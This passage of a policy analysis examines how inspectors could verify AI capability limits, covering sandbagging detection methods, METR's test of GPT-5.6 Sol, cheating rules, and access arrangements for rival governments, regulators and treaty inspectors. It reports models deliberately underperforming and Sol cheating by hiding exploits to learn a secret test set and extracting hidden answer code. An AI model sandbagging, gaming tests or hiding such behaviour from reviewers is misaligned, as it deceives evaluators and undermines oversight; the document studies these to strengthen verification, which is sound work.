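Niyigaba and colleagues prompted four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to give wrong answers, and looked inside them for a general sign of sandbagging. They studied attention heads, components that move information between different parts of a text. In all four models, heads that normally worked together were less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching off the most affected heads recovered some of the hidden performance and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. This method also requires honest and sandbagged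 answers from the same model.

Reinforcement learning looks less dependable. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that it failed to recover the hidden abilities of some models they had built to resist it, although training on correct examples succeeded. This may be a weakness in tests that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss, though there is no sign that gpt-oss was resisting.

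Models may also underperform because of what they read in a prompt. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that prompts designed to make models more aware of a test led them to underperform more. When the task was writing code, however, models sometimes stated in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then wrote correct code anyway. This gives inspectors another reason to prefer tasks with outputs they can run and check, but such tasks don't protect them from a developer who trains a model to sandbag. Oak sandbagged on hacking puzzles because the red team had trained it to.

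### What can cause an elicitation gap

When inspectors get a much higher score than the reference protocol did, sandbagging is only one possible reason. The reference harness may be a poor fit for the model, as ARC Prize's Standard harness was for GPT-6 Astra, or the inspectors' training may have taught the model something it couldn't do before. Inspectors can't tell the cause from the size of the gap. Astra gained at least 36 points from a change of harness, about as much as Oak gained from one hacking example.

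The most useful control is to run the same elicitation on comparison models that nobody suspects of hiding capability. In a made-up example, the tested model scores 30% under the reference protocol. The inspectors first change only the harness. The tested model rises to 38%, and two comparison models gain 7 and 10 points. The original harness was therefore poor for all three models, and the parties may need a new version of the protocol. The inspectors then fine-tune all three models on one correct example. The tested model gains another 32 points, reaching 70%, while the comparison models gain 5 and 12. If the example had taught a new skill, the comparison models should have learned it too, so at least 20 of the 32 points need another explanation.

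Sandbagging is one possible explanation. Another is that the comparison models may have had more preparation for this kind of task, which would leave them less to gain. The raw GPT-4 that METR tested did far worse than the released version, though it wasn't hiding anything. A good comparison model therefore needs similar general ability and preparation, and the inspectors need several, because the honest models in the game varied widely in how they responded.

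The best comparison would probably be an earlier copy of the tested model, from before anyone might have hidden the ability. In the auditing game, the blue team wasn't allowed to identify the original models, because comparing scores with them would have made the team's job too easy. A treaty could let inspectors make this comparison by requiring developers to keep copies from several stages of training. A developer could still hide an ability from the beginning or hand over a doctored copy, so inspectors would need proof of where each copy came from.

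Training on one example can show a model what a good answer looks like, but it can't teach much virology. If the score on unrelated held-out questions jumps after that one example, the model almost certainly had most of the knowledge already. A slow rise over thousands of examples may mean the model is learning something new, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging, since it took hundreds of examples to recover the 2024 models' hidden knowledge on the multiple-choice questions.

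Oak's result shows that even a well-chosen test can greatly overstate concealment. One example raised its hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the other 22 points were not part of what the red team had hidden. Inspectors who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have concluded that the red team hid almost three times as much as it did. All 35 points could still matter for a capability limit, because anyone with the weights could get the higher score with one good example.

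Some controls work on a single model. *Propensities Please*, a 2026 paper on exposing misaligned models, gives a model the same kind of task with and without a note warning that high scorers will have an ability removed. The harness is the same both times and no training takes place, so neither can explain a lower score when the note is there. This control could catch a model that holds back to protect itself, but it would probably miss one whose developer had trained it to fail a certain kind of task regardless of the stakes.

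Someone who knows nothing will get about 25% on four-option questions, so a score well below that suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. Psychologists have used this test for decades to catch people who fake memory problems. The test may not work as well on language models. According to its title, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer.

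Le and colleagues ran two further checks that inspectors could copy. They made a random change of the same size to the model, which should not recover anything, and made the real change to the honest version, which should not harm it. If a random change raises the score as much as the real one, the inspectors haven't found a hidden ability.

These controls help explain a gap, but they are less useful when the inspectors find none. Jang and colleagues recommend checking that the same training works on a model that isn't hiding anything, since otherwise an unchanged score may only mean that the training setup is broken. The parties could also have a neutral body slip a few locked models in among those the inspectors test. If the inspectors missed those, their failure to raise the real model's score would be weak evidence that it was hiding nothing. If they found them all, the parties would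 have better grounds for trusting the result, though a state might still hide an ability in a way the neutral body hadn't thought of.

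## GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three scores

A model's score will be too low if the model hides an ability, and can be too high or too low if it cheats, depending on how the testers count the cheating. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got scores of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from the same set of runs.

### What the hours measure

These figures are time horizons like the ones AISI used for hacking tasks, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

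METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H* the chance is one half, so *H* is the horizon. The horizon in METR's 2024 example protocol came from a different formula, so the two aren't interchangeable.

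To place the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR put its horizon at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

METR used the same suite for Sol. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

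### How Sol cheated

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR used both through OpenAI's API and could read the model's raw reasoning. It also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) does not list the model's weights among the materials provided. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

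METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what was in a secret test set. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

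METR normally counts cheating as failure. For Sol, it published what would happen under two other rules as well.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The intervals don't reflect this difference, because each one is calculated as if its scoring rule were right.

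### Why discarding the runs doesn't help

Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can remove the evidence that matters most, even though it gives the model neither credit nor blame. In a made-up case, a model makes six attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the testers discard those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats all six times, its success rate is 0% when cheating counts as failure and 100% when it counts as success, and discarding the runs leaves no result for the task.

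METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks in this way. With so few long tasks in the suite, the curve depends mostly on shorter ones, and small differences in success rates on those can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose the remaining runs show a model succeeding at 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points reaches 50% at 64 hours. If the success rate at eight hours is 80% instead, the curve reaches 50% at 280 hours. The upper end of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is that high mainly because the long tasks were missing, so it is little evidence of what Sol can do.

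Discarding the cheating runs may also bias the result. It is fair only if the model, without cheating, would have succeeded as often in those runs as in the honest runs on the same task. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the testers discard runs it would have failed, and its estimated horizon is too long. METR's summary doesn't show whether Sol behaved like this.

More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A group of governments could afford that, but a model that cheats on the old long tasks might cheat on the new ones too.

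### METR's judgement of the model

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

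That was probably the best available evidence, but rival governments couldn't use it to settle a dispute. The other scores came from the company whose model was being tested, and relying on a trend would miss a model that departs from it.

A later result from outside METR also casts doubt on the 270-hour estimate. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Sol 162 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol could really do most 270-hour tasks, its score below both would be surprising. But the index doesn't measure time horizons, and some of its benchmarks may have loopholes too.

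In August 2026, METR's public list of time horizons still had no entry for Sol, and METR still described its method as having human reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score them. The broader difficulty of measurement continued into November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models and described AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

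### A dispute that more runs can't settle

If two governments get different results by chance, they can run the test again and the results should converge. Sol's scores differ because cheating can be counted as failure or success. If an agreement set its limit at a horizon of 50 hours, the tested party and the inspectors could have identical logs, agree about everything Sol did, and still report results on opposite sides of the limit. The tested party could count cheating as failure and report 11.3 hours, with the whole confidence interval below the limit. The inspectors could count it as success and report more than five times the limit.

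Repeating the runs would narrow the intervals, but the new runs would also contain cheating, and each side would count it as before. A repeat might produce a few honest attempts at tasks that had none, which would help with the score that discards cheating attempts. If Sol cheats on those tasks nearly every time, though, it would take many runs to get them.

The parties can change the test instead. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika of the non-profit Center for AI Safety says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes work. If testers closed the loopholes, stated the rules clearly and reran the affected tasks, they would get fewer ambiguous runs, but they would also have a new version of the protocol.

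### Whether an exploit counts as capability

There is a good case for counting at least some exploits on the elicitation track, where inspectors want to know what a model could do for someone who doesn't care about rules. Sol smuggled code into a system and learned something the system was supposed to keep secret. If an agreement limits hacking ability, it would be strange to record that exploit as a failure.

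The reference track has the narrower purpose of measuring the skill the tasks were built to test. An exploit works only until someone fixes the bug, so a score that included exploits could drop after every fix even if the model hadn't changed. Counting exploits would also favour models that ignore the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, makes this point about fair comparisons in the *Background* to its work on cheating.

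The main objection to counting exploits is that they may show only a flaw in the test. CAISI found examples in its own logs. On CVE-Bench, a model has to break into a server through a particular known vulnerability, but the grader checks only whether the intended effect has occurred. GPT-4o, an older and fairly weak model, was supposed to craft a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. CAISI found that several models had passed the same few tasks with similar shortcuts, which is better evidence of flaws in those tasks than of the models' abilities.

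Exploits also distort time horizons. A model that finds an answer file in a task that takes a person 20 hours gets credit for 20 hours of engineering, although a person who knew about the file might have copied it in ten minutes. So the 270-hour figure doesn't measure Sol's hacking ability either, because it combines honest engineering with exploits and scores both by how long the task takes a person.

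As a reasonable compromise, the elicitation team could report two results. The first would count exploits as failures, as the reference track does, so the parties can still calculate the elicitation gap. The second would list the exploits separately, with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need to find each hole. Finding a hole that would take a security expert two days is serious evidence about the model's hacking ability. If every model finds the hole, or an expert could find it in five minutes, the task needs fixing.

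### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

CAISI's guidance (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) dates from late 2025, before METR tested Sol. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The model's intentions don't matter under this definition. The guidance distinguishes finding a leaked solution, for instance by looking up a hacking puzzle online, from gaming the grader, as GPT-4o did.

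Cheating rarely succeeded in CAISI's logs. It produced 4.8% of results on CVE-Bench, 0.3% on the Cybench hacking puzzles and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and these figures are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, but none guessed right. Newer models may cheat more. In 2026 the UK's AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

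CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that when cheating is rare, evaluators may be able to find the affected runs by hand and discard them. When it is common and affects many tasks, the scoring system might automatically mark those runs as failures. The second rule seems to apply to Sol, which would make 11.3 hours the reference score. But a treaty would need a numerical threshold for "common", because otherwise a party could wait for the results and then call the cheating rare or common, whichever suited it.

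Marking cheating as failure also gives a government that wants a low compliance score a reason to train its model to look for shortcuts on every long task. The model would fail them all, however capable it was, and nobody would have to hide anything. The parties could guard against this by agreeing to discard a reference score if the model cheats on more than a certain share of the long runs.

They would also have to agree on the rules of each task. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only by reading their transcripts. It now runs coding tests offline. For hacking tests, it allows models to install software and visit approved sites. It notes that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure a model's ceiling, so an elicitation team might reasonably allow what the reference protocol forbids.

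CAISI also rewrote vague instructions. On CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up additional details of a vulnerability, though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new instructions allow the download, forbid looking up analyses or exploits, and state that causing the right effect by another route will count as failure.

Someone must then decide which runs broke the rules. CAISI has several language models review each transcript, and people check what the models flag. The models were much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, because the answers to hacking puzzles are hidden in so many odd places that legitimate work can look like cheating. Rivals could dispute any flagged run, because if cheating counts as failure, the tested party gains when a run is flagged and the inspectors gain when it is cleared. The final decision should therefore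 belong to reviewers whom neither side employs, or at least to a panel with members from both.

A low cheating rate may not mean that this problem has gone away. The security company Gray Swan, whose results appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, found such behaviour in only 0.8% of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests and 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. METR was partly reassured by how openly Sol cheated, and said it might worry more about a later model that seemed to behave better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Cheating that the reviewers miss counts as honest success in the reference score, and could put a model over a limit it can't reach without cheating.

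## Who runs the maximal-effort test: rival governments, regulators or treaty inspectors

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI decided what METR could see and could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. Rival governments are unlikely to accept a compliance check on those terms. The maximal-effort test could instead be run by the rival government, a regulator or treaty inspectors. The choice affects the testers' incentive to try hard, what they can do to the model, and how much of their work the other side sees.

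### Testing a rival's model without asking

The American and British governments already test Chinese models without needing permission, because the developers publish the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its refusals and examine its internal activity. The developer can't watch the tests or quietly swap in a weaker model. A foreign government that wants to test a closed model can only send requests to the company's servers, if the company will sell it access.

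CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China, in April. It ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. One benchmark, PortBench, is a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

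To get a single figure from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

The agency estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

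CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used much the same method on another Chinese model in July. The testers downloaded the weights and ran a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The UK's AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the same month. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The table shows which American models the two Chinese ones matched, with the age difference in brackets.

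| Source of the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (about 2 months) | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 (8 months) | GPT-5.2 (6 months) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months) | Claude Opus 4.6 (4 months) |
| AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7 months) | Claude Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months) |

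DeepSeek V4 was therefore either two or eight months behind, depending on who chose the tests. This gap could have arisen without cheating, because DeepSeek reported benchmarks where its model did well and left out several where it did worse. On hacking alone, the two governments agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement is encouraging because they used different tasks, but the two institutes are partners and would have had little reason to dispute each other's results.

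A lag in months is also of limited use under a capability limit. It measures the distance to the American frontier, which keeps moving, but the parties would need to know the distance to a fixed threshold.

Without a model's weights, testers may be unable to run all their tests. Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported joint results on 23 July and said they had run only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, in which models write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

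*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The South China Morning Post article describes those models as unnamed, so an outsider who wanted to check the 76.2% wouldn't know which ones to run. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which matters more than its average for a capability limit on hacking.

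Even the governments' own figures changed slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. The joint report doesn't explain the increase, which is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are not known to have replied publicly to any of these government results. An agreement would need to give the tested party a right to reply and the logs it needs to do so.

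### How hard the governments tried

These tests were much closer to a reference track than to a maximal-effort one. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent from a public toolkit, with fixed budgets. It didn't train the models further or remove the refusals their developers had trained into them, although it had the weights and could have done both. It turned off the outer safety filters on the American models, which made the comparison reasonably fair because self-hosted Chinese models have no such filters.

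Its budgets are also easy to misread. The limit on PortBench was one million "weighted" tokens, calculated by adding all output tokens, 23% of distinct input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. An agent repeatedly sends the same text back to the model, so a government that counted every token equally would allow far less work under the same limit.

AISI states that it made no special effort at elicitation and that its results therefore "likely slightly" underestimate what the open models can do. It had some grounds for saying "slightly", because the Chinese models still matched the same American ones when it raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task. But nobody can know that the shortfall is slight without also trying other harnesses, which made a large difference to Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking.

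Money was probably not the obstacle. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand DeepSeek runs with different prompts and harnesses would cost less than $1,200. People who know how to improve a model's results are scarcer, and a government may prefer to have them work on its own models.

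A private test from November 2026 suggests how much the choice of task and harness can matter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli firm, ran seven models in its own system of four cooperating agents. Each model investigated the same 100 leads in web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any tested model from Google, OpenAI or xAI. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs.

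This doesn't contradict the government results, because the models and tasks were different and A Security tested no Anthropic models. But a government that had tested Chinese models only in a plain harness would be unwise to tell its leaders that those models were safely behind.

### What a rival gains from the answer

A rival government has the strongest reason to search hard for hidden capability, because it would suffer if it missed any. It also has reasons both to overstate and to understate what it finds.

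Without an agreement, a government may want the foreign model to look weak so that people buy the domestic one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and the Commerce Secretary used the report to declare that American AI dominates. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese reader would notice that they came from the Commerce Department, which is responsible for promoting American business.

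A government may also want the foreign model to look dangerous so that it can restrict the model. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, proposes that the US government and American developers together write standards for trustworthy models. It predicts that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. The proposed tests cover security and ideological bias more than raw capability. Still, a tested party would have little reason to cooperate with a test written by its competitors.

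Under a capability limit, inspectors would have a stronger motive to overstate a rival's score, since a high enough score would bring restrictions on that rival. They could inflate the score by tuning the model on the held-out tasks, counting exploits of the test as successes, or letting a human expert do the hard part. Inspectors should therefore have to demonstrate what they claim. If they say a model can complete a 14-hour hacking task, they should be able to make it do so again on a new task while the other party's experts watch.

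Open weights also help here, because anyone can repeat a test on the same model. Outsiders would probably soon expose a false claim about DeepSeek V4's performance on a public benchmark, but a false claim based on PortBench would be much harder to expose because they don't have the tasks.

A rival government might also withhold a true result. Suppose American inspectors have a secret harness that raises almost any model's hacking score from 30% to 60%. If they use it openly on a Chinese model, they show its developer how to get more out of the model, and perhaps how American agencies break into networks. They may prefer to publish only the 30% score, knowing that it understates the model's ability.

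Some of the evidence on Chinese models is already secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), part of the US Congress, lists a classified annex in its November report on them. The committee found that these models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That may well be true, and it fits what researchers found with Cedar and Oak. But a developer can't answer secret evidence, so an agreement shouldn't let any party use it to show a violation.

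Low scores may not reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, writes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, while people in Washington kept saying China was catching up. She asked them how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Their worry has some basis, since a developer may hold back a better model than the one it publishes, and a test of the published weights can't rule that out.

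Companies that test models also have an interest in the results. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST estimated in 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems in hacking. Anthropic tested the same model and found that it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own restricted model, Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, and a result showing a small lead supports the case for measures to widen it. Nothing suggests that this interest affected Anthropic's test. But Anthropic's figures make the gap sound much smaller than NIST's estimate does, and people can quote whichever they prefer.

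Rival testing's biggest weakness is that it works in only one direction. The leading Chinese developers publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs and don't offer their services in China. American testers could therefore do to GLM-5.3 almost everything that OpenAI did to gpt-oss, but Chinese testers could do very little to GPT-6 Astra. China would be foolish to accept an agreement on that basis. Such an agreement would also give Chinese developers a good reason to stop publishing weights, because only openly released models would be exposed to unlimited foreign testing.

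### Regulators

A regulator can demand access to a closed model from a company that wants to do business in its territory. The European Union has gone furthest in this. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

The Code's standards for the most capable models cover both tracks. When eliciting a model's capabilities, companies should use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, such as more computation, better tools and harnesses, prompt engineering and further training. Their effort should at least match what a realistic misuser could manage. Results should also be reproducible, so that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can support this by having outsiders repeat its tests or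 by giving the EU's AI Office its code and a description of its elicitation methods.

However, the Code doesn't require two separate scores. A company could satisfy it with one thoroughly elicited and well-documented result. If an outsider then got a higher score with a new method, the company's report wouldn't show how much of that score depended on elicitation.

The company also does most of the testing itself. The Code does call for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and for them to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. It does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 Anthropic gave AISI and the research group Apollo a week or less with Claude Sonnet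 4.5. In that time, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually can't build a new harness or repeat failed tests.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to test a model itself, either to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through the company's programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

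Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to. This could be useful for an elicitation track because the panel could act on a result from anyone, including a foreign government or a university, without having to accept it as proof.

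The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. No Article 92 evaluation or Article 90 alert is publicly known since then, although the Commission does not have to announce a request for access. Outsiders therefore cannot say how deep that access would go in practice, or whether a company would challenge it in court.

A regulator has less reason than a rival government to exaggerate, since it doesn't gain if the company loses, but it may also have too little reason to test thoroughly. The EU wants AI companies to invest and sell there, and its AI Office has far fewer specialists than the companies it supervises. Its authority is also limited by territory and purpose. The AI Act covers models on the European market, so it wouldn't apply to a model that a foreign army kept for its own use, the kind a rival would probably fear most.

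### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to make "appropriate access" more precise by dividing it into three levels based on what companies already allow. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read the raw reasoning, switch off safety filters, and use a version without refusals and copies from earlier in training | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, outline of its own test results | At least 20 business days |
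| AL2 | Train the model on their own data, change how it picks tokens, and see the probability of each token | Full description of its test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | See and change the model's internal activity, and train it towards any goal they choose | Full test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, design of its harness | More than 20 business days |

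Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods more innovative than the state of the art. This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that others are possible. By their measure, METR's access to Sol was mostly AL1.

AL1 includes the earlier copies of the model that inspectors would need as a control. It also allows new prompts, but these barely affected Cedar in the auditing game. AL2 adds further training, which recovered what both sandbaggers were hiding. AL3 adds probes and changes to the model's internals, which have had mixed results.

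An elicitation track should therefore require at least AL2. Charnock and colleagues consider this level clearly feasible for companies today and unlikely to create serious security risks. But they were thinking of outside evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements and can be sued for breaking them. A government can do little about a foreign intelligence officer who breaks such an agreement, and even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design.

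AL2 also offers less protection than it seems to when the developer runs the training on its own servers. A dishonest developer could train the model so weakly on the inspectors' examples that it barely changes. The model would then fail to improve, just as a model with no hidden capabilities would. Inspectors could catch this by having the same service train a locked model, but only if the developer couldn't tell it apart from the model being tested. It would be safer for inspectors to run the training on machines the developer doesn't control.

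### Treaty inspectors and secure facilities

Proposals for treaty verification mostly try to protect one side's weights while assuring the other side that the test is real. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas in a chip that run only code both parties have approved and don't let either party read the other's secrets. Because existing chips might not resist a determined state, they also discuss mutually trusted data centres, which every party considers secure enough not to leak. They argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready.

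*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes something similar on a smaller scale, with small clusters of chips that both sides can guard. In a maximal-effort test, the tested party might bring its weights in encrypted form, and inspectors would check their fingerprint. The inspectors would then run their harnesses and training inside the cluster. Only an agreed set of results would leave the building, and both parties would watch the staff erase the machines.

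A sealed chip suits the reference track better than the elicitation track, because the reference protocol is a fixed program that both sides can read months beforehand. Elicitation is improvised, and a team may build a new harness within hours of reading a failed run. If the tested party must approve every change, it can slow the team down and will learn all of the team's methods. The parties could instead agree on a sealed workspace where inspectors may run anything they like, with strict limits on what leaves it.

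Those limits can protect the weights well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes a terabyte. If only a gigabyte can leave each day, smuggling out a full copy would take about 1,000 days. But a gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens, enough to train another model to do much of what the first can do. The House Homeland Security Committee already attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and would presumably object to Chinese inspectors collecting transcripts of an American model's best work. The transcripts may therefore have to stay in the facility, where both sides' experts can read them.

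The cluster also has to be big enough for serious retraining of a leading model, which needs many more chips than running a few hundred tests. If the parties build a small facility because it is easier to guard, they will limit the elicitation effort without having discussed that limit.

Better chip security can confirm which model the inspectors tested and what they did to it, but not that their elicitation was sufficient. Scher and Thiergart wanted proof of sufficient elicitation but doubted it would stay possible.

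The best available evidence may come from the company's engineers, who usually know whether their own harness gets 30% or 70% on a hacking test. Both reports discuss whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, mainly as ways to catch hidden chips or secret training. Inspectors could also ask staff for the best score they had ever seen the model get, and how they got it. Although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such methods depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they can lie, one honest engineer could save inspectors months of guessing.

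A tested party may refuse to let inspectors retrain its model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear agreements a refusal to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation or as a procedural violation. The same rule would make sense for an elicitation track, but only if the agreement states exactly what inspectors may ask for. Otherwise, a rival could demand something no government would grant and call the refusal a breach. The report also calls for safeguards against abuse by the verifiers, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

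International staff would have less reason to distort a result than a rival government's staff, but perhaps also less skill and less to lose if they missed something. An agreement could use both, with the rival's specialists designing the elicitation because they have the strongest motive to find a hidden ability. International staff would run the facility, apply the scoring rules and repeat the important results on new held-out tasks. Each side would test the other's closed models in the same kind of facility, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988.

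### How far this has got

Nothing like that exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart expected most verification methods to need years of research. Companies came closest in September 2026, when Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could learn how a company gets the best performance from its own models, which would solve the problem that ARC Prize had with OpenAI's memory settings. No published test by such an evaluator is known so far, and a foreign government would want to know who chose the evaluators and who could dismiss them.

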